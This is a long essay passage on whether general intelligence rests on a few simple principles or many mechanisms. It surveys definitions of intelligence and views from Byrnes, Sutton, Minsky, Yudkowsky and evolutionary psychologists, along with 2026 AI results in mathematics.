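# Whether general intelligence rests on a few simple principles, and whether people can describe how their abilities form one self

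## The two questions and the terms they need

General intelligence is the ability to learn and to solve problems across very different domains, including unfamiliar ones. A woman walking in the hills uses it when she reads a map, sees that the ridge path will take three more hours, remembers that she promised to phone her brother at six, and decides to turn back. She can tell a companion that the path is too long and that she wants to keep her promise, but she can't explain how the map, the memory and the decision came together. She does not know why the promise came to mind just then, or how she weighed it against a distance on paper.

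An episode like this raises two questions, and researchers disagree about what lies behind it. The first question is whether general intelligence rests on a few simple principles. A principle here is a rule or mechanism that can be stated in general terms and explains many abilities at once. The rival view is that intelligence is a collection of many different mechanisms. The second question is whether people can describe how their abilities form one self, meaning a single person who reads, remembers and decides.

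Artificial intelligence connects the two questions. Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that first learn to predict text, most of it written by people, and then usually get further training from feedback or reward. If some principle joins abilities together but nobody can describe it, human writing may not contain it.

### Three definitions of general intelligence

On September 6, 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived." He was referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an artificial system with general intelligence at or above the human level. The consultancy Forrester reports in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given no evidence and no definitions. The complaint about definitions was fair, because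 several are in use and the choice among them affects how much of the argument about simplicity is still open.

The most abstract comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who define intelligence purely by performance. An agent acts in an environment and receives observations and rewards in return. Its score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. The sum runs over every environment whose behaviour a computer program could describe. K(μ) is the environment's description length, also called its Kolmogorov complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a ten-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one with a twenty-bit description.

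IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does very badly on this measure because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in almost all the simple ones. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action brought reward after which observation would outscore it. Nobody can calculate the scores exactly, because no program can compute K for every case. Simplicity enters the formula only as a property of environments, and Legg and Hutter put no limits on the agent's internal workings. A compact rule and a huge collection of separate tricks would get the same score if they earned the same rewards, so the definition leaves open whether general intelligence rests on a few simple principles.

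François Chollet, then at Google, objected that developers can bring a system to any level of skill at a known task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data, even if it hardly generalises. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over some scope of tasks, given its priors (what it has at the start), its experience, and how difficult the tasks make generalisation. Description length also measures that difficulty. Suppose the shortest program that does well enough on the test is 1,000 bits long, and producing it from the shortest perfect program for the training situations takes 300 further bits. The generalisation difficulty is then 300/1,000, or 0.3. If the training program already passes the test, the difficulty is zero, and passing is no evidence of intelligence.

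On this view, even an enormous store of skills is not intelligent. The intelligence is in whatever acquired the skills, and the question becomes whether that is simple. Chollet also rejects the idea of one absolute scale. If there were a universal intelligence and humans had it, AI would be "a riddle to be solved", but human intellect looks too specialised for that. For example, people can find a route close to the shortest through a small set of points on a flat surface almost as fast as they can look at them. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), whose co-authors include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, also doubt that humans are truly general, and conclude that AI should aim for superhuman specialisation instead.

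A third definition, from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), counts an AI as AGI if it matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on ability tests. Ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, count for 10% each. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. The models are old now, but their uneven results show the appeal of scoring each ability separately, since a single total would have hidden the zero.

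Hendrycks and colleagues write that human cognition is "not a monolithic capability", so their definition leans towards the many-mechanisms view. It does not settle the matter, because the ten scores describe what people can do, and one mechanism could underlie several of them. The general factor, the single statistical dimension that runs through most ability tests, may be such a mechanism, but that question needs its own treatment. Weighting the ten scores equally is also a choice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the underlying theory, which psychologists developed without AI in mind, from the later decisions about weighting and pass marks, which the theory's users ought to disclose.

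Those decisions affect the score a good deal. A plain average lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces it with a family of averages that penalise imbalance, on the ground that abilities depend on one another, and GPT-5's score drops to about 24%. The walker in the hills, for example, would not have reached the phone if she could read maps superbly but could not hold on to a promise.

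### Four senses of "simple"

Someone who calls intelligence simple may mean that its principles are few, short, easy to understand, or able to run with little computation. People switch between these meanings, but principles can be simple in one sense and not in another.

Shortness has the most exact meaning, which is a small description length. A tiny program can print a string of a trillion zeros, whereas a typical random string of the same length has no program much shorter than itself. Changing the programming language changes the measure by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages. That amount is negligible for very long objects, but it matters more for the claim that intelligence fits on a page, because much of the answer could be built into the language.

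Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, take seriously the hypothesis that a few principles, rather than an "encyclopedic list of heuristics", could explain human and animal intelligence. But counting principles is less precise, because anyone can turn ten rules into one by joining them with "and". A small number therefore means little unless the combined statement is also short.

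*How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) uses "intelligibility" to mean ease of understanding. A telephone directory is easy to understand but long, while the shortest program for some task may be as hard to understand as a compressed file. Michael Nielsen's answer, in the appendix *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?* to the textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, makes sense only if these meanings are kept separate. He doubts that anyone will ever find a program of up to a thousand lines that implements artificial intelligence. He still expects the key to be simple, powerful ideas, and thinks the field will need many of them. So on his account each idea is easy to understand, but the whole is neither very short nor made of only a few parts.

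The mathematics can mislead about how much computation general intelligence needs. Salamon and colleagues point out that some general-purpose learning algorithms fit easily into 100 lines of Python and, as data accumulates, predict any source at least as well as any other computable predictor, but these algorithms need infinite computing power. Goyal and Bengio make a milder version of the point with a comparison to physics, where a few laws govern a complex system but simulating it can still take an enormous amount of calculation. An engineer with finite computing power needs principles that are both short and practical to run, and the existence of a short program does not show that such principles exist.

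### Learning algorithm and learned content

It also matters whether the learning algorithm or the learned content is supposed to be simple. A learning algorithm is the procedure by which a system changes with experience. Learned content is the knowledge and skill the system acquires, which a brain stores in its synapses and a neural network stores in its weights. Chollet's definition of intelligence makes this distinction by separating an "intelligent system" from the "skill programs" it generates. When a neural network learns a video game, the training procedure is the intelligent system, and the finished network that plays the game is a skill program.

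Skill and the ability to learn are easy to confuse because they occur together in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have been able to learn it, and probably could have learned much else. If a machine plays equally well, that may only be evidence of its engineers' intelligence.

Nielsen roughly estimates that the human genome holds 6 billion bits, from about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each. Even a coarse description of the brain's connections would take about 70 quadrillion bits, more than ten million times as many. The genome is therefore too small to list the connections. It can at most specify an architecture and ways of changing it, and growth and experience must determine the rest. Six billion bits is still far from simple, and much of the genome concerns other parts of the body, such as livers and bones, so the figure is only a loose upper limit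 on what is inborn.

The serious claim that intelligence is simple is therefore about the algorithm, since what an educated adult knows would plainly take a long description. The algorithm and the knowledge aren't sharply separate, however, because knowledge helps people learn. Someone who knows algebra learns physics faster, and Chollet concedes that the line between knowing something and knowing how to learn is partly subjective. This affects the second question too. Whatever let the walker use both her map and her promise in one decision could be part of an inborn algorithm or something children acquire, and the two possibilities call for different evidence.

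### The linked argument

Put together, the two questions yield an argument against relying on human data:

1. General intelligence rests on a few principles, including one for joining abilities.
2. Human data records what minds produce, and does not record these principles.
3. People cannot supply the principles by describing themselves.
4. So training on human data is a poor way to find them.

Mostly different people defend each step. The Poggio Lab at MIT holds that intelligence must rest on fundamental principles, as physics does, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues for a simple learning core in the brain. The part about joining is much less developed. Goyal and Bengio list several candidate principles and say it is mostly an open question how to combine them efficiently in a single system.

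In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that text and images are behaviour, and that the thinking that caused the behaviour is a hidden variable that rarely appears in the data used to train AI models. They propose to expose it with brain recordings, eye-tracking and "think-aloud" sessions, in which people describe their steps as they work. The think-aloud sessions would make little sense if self-description were worthless. Goyal and Bengio give some support to the claim about self-description. They note that people can name position and velocity but may find it hard to explain how they intuitively relate the two.

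Tsvi Benson-Tilsen partly supports this conclusion in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a dialogue with Abram Demski. He says that a strong mind needs "a bunch of algorithmic ideas" which evolution found and humans mostly lack, though "a bunch" may be more than a few. Demski replies that training by reward on tasks with checkable answers can take a model past the level of the human text it started from.

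*Artificial Addition*, a parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), comes closest to stating the whole idea. In its imaginary world, people add by instinct without knowing how. Their calculators are lookup tables that experts fill in by hand, and "two hundred plus two hundred" produces an error. Some people propose entering more facts. Others want a machine that can read natural language and collect sums from the Web. All these proposals try to work around a missing insight, the simple rule for addition.

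The parable has a simple principle, people who cannot report it, and machines that merely play back its products, but nothing about joining abilities into one self. Later developments also fit it poorly. *The world where LLMs are possible* (2023) observes that learning from web text turned out to work for a wide range of intellectual tasks, and that language is a part of intelligence in a way that it is not a part of arithmetic. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, on the website for Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, now denies that training on human text is a fundamental limitation. No single author appears to have defended all four steps of the argument, which is best read as a combination of claims from people who would not all accept the result.

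The argument's first three steps are at least partly empirical. Mathematics can show that short general learners exist, but only evidence about brains and working AI systems can show that real intelligence resembles them. If it doesn't, there is no small set of principles for the data to omit or for people to fail to report, and the rest of the argument doesn't apply. A weaker worry would remain, since human data could leave out many mechanisms as easily as a few.

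The rest of the argument depends on the claim about data, which is ambiguous. It could mean only that text consists of the products of thought, which is obvious. The argument needs the much stronger claim that the principles are hard to infer from those products, which experiments can test. People can sometimes infer a principle from a record that doesn't include it. Gravity appears nowhere in tables of planetary positions, but astronomers found regularities in them from which Newton worked out a law. If the stronger claim is false, the conclusion fails even if people are very bad at describing themselves. If people turn out to be good at describing themselves, the claim about data is also in doubt, because their descriptions are human data.

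Finally, "find" could mean that a scientist becomes able to state the principles, or that a trained system comes to use them. Evolution produced minds without anyone stating the principles. Engineers may also have already built some of the principles into the training algorithm, in which case human data would only need to supply the content.

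## The case that a few simple principles are enough

Unlike most people who think that a few principles explain intelligence, Goyal and Bengio say which ones. They describe the principles as inductive biases, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. Every learner has some, because many different rules fit any finite set of examples. They hypothesise that deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) succeeded partly because engineers had already built good biases into the networks, and that it needs more of them to match the human ability to cope with unfamiliar situations.

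Their comparison with the laws of physics also illustrates the kind of knowledge a learner should seek. E = mc² holds whatever else changes, but an equation in which a country's output grows by 5% a year, plus some noise, may fit for a while and then fail when circumstances change.

They propose six further biases, which can all be illustrated by a man whose car won't start. He thinks about causes such as the battery and the starter motor, not about the patches of colour reaching his eyes. Since the car ran yesterday, he assumes that only one thing has changed. What he knows about flat batteries applies to any car. He assumes that the headlights depend on the battery and the switch, and ignores the tyres. He links leaving the lights on last night to the dead engine this morning without going through the hours in between. Because he wants to get to work, he pays more attention to the clicking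 under the bonnet than to the birdsong.

Goyal and Bengio list seven biases that neural networks already use and six new ones. Thirteen is a fairly long list for "a few", but some of them overlap. Four of the seven are versions of the idea that when the input shifts or changes order, the output should change in a corresponding way. A network with this bias that can find a cat on the left of a picture can also find it on the right. Several of the six new ones assume that each thing depends on only a few others.

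A harder problem for the hypothesis is that biases and data can replace each other. Goyal and Bengio describe built-in structure as "training data in disguise". A good bias may let a learner need exponentially fewer examples, but the advantage can shrink when examples are plentiful. They therefore expect it to show most clearly on new tasks with little data. A company with enough text and computing power might make a lot of progress without the missing principles.

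### Byrnes's argument from one brain design

Byrnes (2025) notes in *Foom & Doom 1* that people with essentially one brain design invented farming, science, computers and rockets. None of these has a straightforward connection to life on the African savannah, so evolution can't have supplied a separate mechanism for each. People also learn new jobs without needing a redesigned brain. Someone learning to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot, for example, improves quickly within a few hours of practice.

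This design also has to fit in the genome, and Byrnes adds that not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. He thinks that most of human intelligence comes from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and that the cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about how it works. A simulation based on a correct and complete theory could see, talk, invent scientific theories and run a company, but existing simulations are far more limited. Byrnes concludes that there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

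Byrnes also thinks LLMs lack this core. In 2025 they could do some of the work of founding a company, but could not take one from a business plan to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. If people were like that, he writes, they would need angels to keep stepping in and assigning them tasks. He believes AI companies are making up for the missing core with enormous amounts of computing and engineering.

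The inventions are strong evidence that one design can be general, but weaker evidence that it is simple. A few hundred mechanisms that happen to combine well might also let people build rockets, though none of them evolved for that. Evolution mostly works by small changes that are each useful on their own, so a design made of many accumulated improvements is plausible, although one of them could account for most of the benefit. The genome sets only a loose upper limit on how complex the design can be. Much of the case for simplicity therefore depends on whether the cortex is as uniform as Byrnes believes.

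Byrnes guesses that, if the core exists, one consumer gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch, using about a thousandth of the computation that went into LLMs in 2022. Once such a system did anything impressive, he thinks perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research would take it to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast, put the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes thinks closing it would take at most about two years of calendar time. He does not want this to happen soon, because he thinks nobody knows how to make such a system safe.

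He bases the graphics-card figure largely on his opinions about what the brain computes, and he doesn't defend it in the essay. The rest of his argument doesn't depend on the figure, since a simple algorithm may still need a warehouse full of chips.

### Candidates for the principle

Byrnes argues that a principle exists, but he can't state it because, he says, nobody yet knows how the cortex works. Several other researchers have proposed one.

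Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), reviewed seventy years of AI in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, programs that relied on general methods and more computing power overtook programs built on researchers' own understanding of the problem. Sutton names search, which tries out possibilities, and learning as two methods that keep improving with more computing power. He considers the contents of minds hopelessly complex and wants engineers to build in only the methods that can acquire them.

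*Reward Is Enough* (2021), which Sutton wrote with David Silver and two others, proposes that the single goal of maximising reward could produce perception, memory, movement and social skill, because each helps to bring reward. A squirrel that maximises its food supply, for example, has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them, climb trees and deal with rivals. Unlike most candidate principles, this one also suggests how abilities join together, since they all serve the same goal. The paper leaves open which learning algorithm would achieve this and how much experience it would need.

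In *On the Principles of Parsimony and Self-Consistency for the Emergence of Intelligence* (2022), Yi Ma, Doris Tsao and Heung-Yeung Shum focus on the learner's model of the world. Parsimony means finding the simple structure in observations and storing it compactly. A film of a rotating cup contains millions of pixel values, but one number, the angle, accounts for most of the change. Self-consistency guards against discarding too much information. The learner regenerates the picture from its compact code, encodes the result again, and corrects itself if the two codes differ.

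Tomaso Poggio's candidate, sparse compositionality, concerns why learning is feasible at all. Many functions with a large number of inputs are built up from simpler functions that each take only a few. Poggio, Hrushikesh Mhaskar and colleagues worked out how much this helps in *Why and When Can Deep-but Not Shallow-Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (2017). To approximate a general function of n inputs to within an error ε, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of

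ε^(−n/m)

units, where m measures how smooth the function is. If the function is a tree of two-input functions, a deep network with the same shape needs only about

(n − 1) × ε^(−2/m)

With eight inputs, an error of 0.1 and m = 1, the comparison is between 100 million units and 700, ignoring constant factors. The result explains why a learner should assume such structure, but not how the learner finds the right tree.

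Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, has a candidate principle that he won't disclose. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that AI models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and said that another student who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well would probably have the better career. Evolution may have prepared people for seeing and walking, but algebra and programming are too recent for that, and people learn them well too. Sutskever infers that humans have a better way of learning and not just better built-in knowledge. His argument is close to Byrnes's argument from farming and rockets and has the same gap, because a better way of learning might still be complicated.

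Most of these proposals answer different questions, so one agent could satisfy all of them. It could maximise reward by search and learning, using a compact model of a world whose structure is sparse. But that agent would combine several principles. To show that there is only one, someone would have to derive some of the proposals from the others. Silver and colleagues attempt this by treating a good world model as something an agent develops because it helps the agent gain reward. Ma, Tsao and Shum could reply that reward can't teach an agent much until it has a decent model. The proposals conflict most clearly over what engineers should do. Sutton warns against building in human ideas about how thinking works, while Goyal and Bengio recommend building in six such ideas.

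An essay on AI risk, *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, gives a more abstract reason to expect a single principle. Its main analogy is Turing-completeness. A system for manipulating data can compute anything that any computer can if it meets one modest requirement, but not if it falls just short. The other analogy is probability theory, where a few reasonable demands on uncertain reasoning lead to a single set of rules. General intelligence might likewise take a single form, which a mind either has or lacks.

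Neither analogy supports so strong a conclusion. Turing-complete systems can be very different inside, and a computer without a program solves no problems. The rules of probability specify how a reasoner should revise its beliefs, but not which beliefs to start from or how to do the calculations in reasonable time. By the essay's own account, outsiders would also find it very hard to tell whether an AI below superintelligence has the property, so the all-or-nothing claim is difficult to test with existing systems.

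### If it is simple, why has nobody found it?

Byrnes argues that researchers could have overlooked a simple principle of intelligence, even though one worth trillions of dollars should have attracted enough attention for someone to find it. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are rare in profitable technologies, but he cites examples such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions causal inference, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave it a simple framework.

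His other example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. Those zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. No one had proved the conjecture by 2025, despite a million-dollar prize. Byrnes argued that the proof need not be extraordinarily complicated, because many proofs that took a lot of work to discover are elegant in hindsight.

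The example has since been tested. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

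*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) called the result "hardly elegant" because it ran to 250,000 pages. Alpöge then admitted that this figure was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the true length at about 60,000 pages. On November 25, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines of Lean, less than half of one percent of the original. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that this shorter proof passed every check.

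So the first proof was more than 200 times as long as it needed to be, and people took five days to find that out. This supports Byrnes on one point, that the length of a first solution is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest. But 76,000 lines is still long, and nobody has yet produced an elegant proof. Rubinstein's own draft guide for human readers is 265 pages long and leaves thirteen hypotheses without full proofs. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but assumes a difficult arithmetic bound without deriving it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

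The way the proof was found also supports Byrnes less than he might have hoped. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, recalls that many people expected a proof to take a deep new insight. As far as mathematicians can tell so far, it needed no new kind of mathematics, and Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search in chess. A number theorist quoted in *No. 035* (Torres, 2026) says that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. If intelligence is like that, engineers could reach it by combining many known techniques, without finding a simple core. An elegant proof may still turn up, but any proof about prime numbers can show at most that a hard question may have a short answer, which leaves open whether intelligence has one.

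### Would a simple principle arrive suddenly?

The basic recipe for training an LLM would fit in about thirty pages, but it took many people many years to get from that recipe to the systems of 2026. A simple core taken from the brain might need a similarly long period of improvement. Its early versions would be inefficient, and engineers could combine them with LLMs, so the change might be gradual.

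Byrnes replies that an LLM gets human-level understanding easily, by imitating human text, whereas a brain-like system would have to build its understanding from scratch. He compares such a system to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting a program like that to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it well past that level takes little more. In a note from July 2026, he adds that people exaggerate how many small algorithmic improvements LLMs needed, and that the real ones arose because LLMs depend on data and computing power in a way that a brain-like system wouldn't.

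AlphaZero is a mixed example, though. Its own training was fast, but game-playing programs took decades to pass through the human range, in chess from the 1950s to the 1990s. Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years therefore looks like the weakest part of his position, but a simple core could exist even if that estimate is wrong. The LLM recipe even somewhat supports a simple core, because it shows that a short learning procedure can produce thousands of different skills.

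### Could LLMs get there first?

Byrnes wrote in 2025 that LLMs would not reach superintelligence, "not soon, not ever", though he said he could be wrong. He thought imitating human text naturally limited them to existing human knowledge, and that it was unclear how to take them much beyond it. He expected them to remain research aids like search engines and code editors.

The events of 2026 contradict both of these claims. In August, Anthropic described how an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's relevant zeros that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. In September, an internal OpenAI model solved another of the million-dollar Millennium problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, as Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported. The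 full Riemann proof followed. Existing human knowledge did not contain these results, so it cannot be the ceiling. McBurnett also quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so Claude was doing more than a code editor does.

Byrnes had already changed his view somewhat before these results. In early 2026 he said on Liron Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates* that he should never have said LLMs would "plateau", since chess engines also keep getting better at chess. When pressed, he supposed that he would have been surprised by how much LLMs could do. He now thinks their limit is in developing new ideas that build on other new ideas. An LLM keeps most of its knowledge in its weights, which are set during training, and anything it works out later has to fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Byrnes thinks an LLM might invent a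 new mathematical concept, but could not absorb it, play with it for months and build a field on top of it.

Byrnes's test is a thought experiment in which millions of LLMs spend thousands of years in a sealed box, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. Humanity, in a comparable position, invented language, science and a global economy. Byrnes doubts the LLMs would keep building up knowledge in the same open-ended way.

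The Riemann proof is only partly relevant here. Marcus stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months and that Claude could not have done it alone. Guidance is not always necessary, since Torres relays a report in *Quanta Magazine* that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each. But in all these cases the models worked within mathematics that people had already developed, and formal proofs are unusual in that a computer can check them. Byrnes's narrower claim is therefore still tenable, but it is much harder to check. His example of the billion-dollar company is more practical, and no AI is publicly known to have built one without human help.

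He could also reply that it hardly matters who finds the core principles. If LLMs discovered a simpler and more powerful learning algorithm next year, he would have been wrong about LLMs but still right that such an algorithm exists.

LLMs may also have part of the core already. *AI and Human Self-Understanding* (Neuroskeptic, 2026) discusses Chandra Sripada's suggestion that people and LLMs may have arrived at some of the same principles of thought. If so, the success of LLMs would count in favour of simple principles and against Byrnes's claim that those principles belong to some other kind of AI. We can't tell from performance alone, since a collection of separate tricks could perform equally well.

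## The case that intelligence is many different mechanisms

In the late 1960s, Marvin Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students at MIT built a robot with a camera and a mechanical hand to look at structures of children's building blocks and copy them. Singh (2003) recounts in *Examining the Society of Mind* that the work took several years and hundreds of small programs. The robot could rarely make out a block's shape from the camera picture alone, so it also needed knowledge about which objects it was likely to see. No single method worked well, even for a task as simple as a toddler's game, and Minsky and Papert came to believe that there is no simple recipe for thinking.

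### Minsky's society of mind

Minsky developed this idea in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He uses "agent" to mean a mental process that is simple enough to understand and has no intelligence of its own. An agency is a group of agents that together do something none of them could do alone.

Minsky's main example, in the chapter *The World of Blocks*, is a child building a tower. The agent in charge is Builder, which only turns on three others, Begin, Add and End. Add turns on Find, Get and Put, which locate a block, pick it up and place it on top. These depend on agents such as Move and Grasp, and so on down to the ones that work the finger joints. As he explains in *Hierarchies*, Builder makes no plans and cannot deal with accidents. The agents are only switches that turn one another on and off, though someone watching from outside would think that Builder knows how to make towers.

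Minsky insists that no agent in his theory may be intelligent, since a theory with a clever agent inside it would leave intelligence unexplained. Such a theory would be like the nineteenth-century chess machine that had a man hidden in the cabinet. Whenever an agent has to do something complicated, Minsky replaces it with a group of simpler ones.

He thought physics was the wrong model for this work, because a single unifying law would not explain how a mind gets many different schemes to cooperate. In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness* he writes that "the trick is that there is no trick". He thinks people get through life without putting a fork in an eye or leaving by the window because they have many imperfect methods. When one method fails, they can try another, look at the problem from another viewpoint, fall back on an earlier version of a skill, or borrow an idea from other people.

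This explains well why minds are hard to break, but it is weaker evidence against a simple learning algorithm. Minsky describes common sense as a society of "hard-earned practical ideas", but one short algorithm might have learned them all, in which case the variety would be in the learned content. He also includes inherited machinery, some of it from fish and reptiles, but doesn't estimate how much of the variety is inborn. The robot example is also less convincing now that engineers can train one neural network to recognise thousands of kinds of object. No one has tested the theory by building much of it. Singh reports that few people have tried, partly because Minsky presented it in fragments.

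Minsky proposed a way for abilities to join together. He thought that a coherent personality emerges from many agents, including critics and censors that hold others back. Allen Newell, another founder of AI, had instead written in 1962 that a problem solver should be "a single personality", wandering among its goals like an explorer. Minsky also proposed agents called K-lines, which form when a mind solves a problem and can later switch the same agents back on. Similarly, recognising an apple activates separate agents for its colour, taste and price.

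K-lines explain how a mind reassembles a combination that worked before. The walker in the hills may never have had to weigh a ridge path against a phone call, in which case she needed a new combination. She probably would not have noticed how she found it, because people steer their minds by simple symbols without knowing how those minds work, as Minsky (1984) wrote in his *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*.

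### Yudkowsky's early view

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) described intelligence as "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He accused AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope that one discovery would explain everything. He said they had tried logic, then parallel processing, then other supposed keys, and had discarded each when it failed instead of combining the useful parts. His later parable about addition suggests nearly the reverse, that AI researchers are missing a simple insight.

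Minsky's agents can often cover for one another, but Yudkowsky compared the parts of a mind to organs such as the heart, which a person cannot live without. On this view, an engineer who builds most of the necessary parts may get no general intelligence at all.

Yudkowsky expected many parts because of how evolution works. If an eye needed five genes, and each were present in a random 20% of the population, only one person in 3,125 would have all five. A gene that was useful only alongside the other four would therefore bring almost no benefit, and selection would not spread it. A new part can spread only when the parts it depends on are already common, and those must have been useful for some other reason. Human intelligence would then be a late addition to many older mechanisms.

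He did not hold this view for long. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he writes that he had believed the 2002 paper was about AI, when it was about the evolutionary psychology of human intelligence. He had since come to see intelligence as a process that narrows the future to a small range of possible outcomes. This definition describes what intelligence does, so it applies to minds with very different parts.

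In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, as evidence for simpler designs. Earlier versions used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and they learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero used a single network, learned only by playing itself, and was superhuman after three days. Yudkowsky counted this against the economist Robin Hanson, who expected powerful AI to need many components from many companies. Hanson replied that programmers already had plenty of simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, but still solved most problems with complicated combinations of them. He thought one more tool was little evidence either way.

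By 2022 Yudkowsky was writing that a fairly simple core structure explains why complicated cognitive machines work. This is technically compatible with the 2002 paper, since a few principles can explain something with many parts, as a few laws of optics explain how eyes work. But in 2002 he blamed AI's failures on the search for a single essence, and he now believes in something close to one. He is less definite about what engineers still lack. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), on the website for his book with Nate Soares, says that closing the gap might take one algorithmic breakthrough or four, and that nobody knows.

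### Why evolution might favour specialists

The 2002 paper relied heavily on Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped found evolutionary psychology. In their 1992 essay *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, which Yudkowsky quotes, they write that evolution has "no privileged tendency" to build in principles that are "simple and general". They think the mind consists largely of modules. A module is a mental mechanism specialised for one kind of task and largely closed to information from the rest of the mind, though Cosmides and Tooby care more about the specialisation than the closure.

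The evolutionary argument starts from the particular problems our ancestors faced, such as finding food, choosing a mate and avoiding snakes. A mechanism designed for one of these problems will usually solve it better than an all-purpose mechanism, as a corkscrew opens wine better than a knife, so selection should favour the specialised mechanism. The problems also differ in what counts as success, so a rule for choosing food is no use for choosing a mate. The only thing the good solutions have in common is that they lead to more surviving descendants, which nobody can observe in time to learn from.

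One argument for many mechanisms is that a general-purpose learner could not learn some useful behaviors, such as avoiding incest. The children of siblings are more likely to have serious inherited disorders, but to discover this from experience, a person would need to have children with a sibling and with other partners, and compare their health. Over thousands of generations, selection can produce an inborn aversion to incest, because people who avoid it tend to have healthier children. A learner without such guidance also has too many courses of action to consider, since ten options at each of ten steps give ten billion combinations.

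In 1989 Cosmides argued that people have evolved a specialised mechanism for detecting cheats. Her evidence came from a puzzle in which people decide which cards to turn over to check a rule, such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Usually fewer than a quarter get it right, but about three quarters do when the rule is that anyone who takes a benefit must give something in return, and the task is to catch cheats. The basic result also fits a broader explanation from Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak, that people learn general rules for reasoning about permission and obligation.

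The argument from incest shows that a learner needs inborn help, but that help could be a few likes and dislikes. A general learner born averse to mating with anyone it grew up with would avoid incest without a special mechanism for reasoning about relatives.

Byrnes's point about farming and rockets is a harder problem for Cosmides and Tooby. They can answer that a mind with more specialised mechanisms can do more things, just as a carpenter with more tools can. A carpenter can make a wardrobe without having a tool designed for making wardrobes. But the carpenter chooses the tools and knows what to do with them, so the theory needs something in the mind that chooses and uses the mechanisms in the same way.

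### Fodor and the problem of joining

The philosopher Jerry Fodor believed the mind has modules, but mainly for perception and language. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he pointed out that what people know often doesn't change what they see. Two lines of equal length look unequal if one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards, even to someone who has just measured them.

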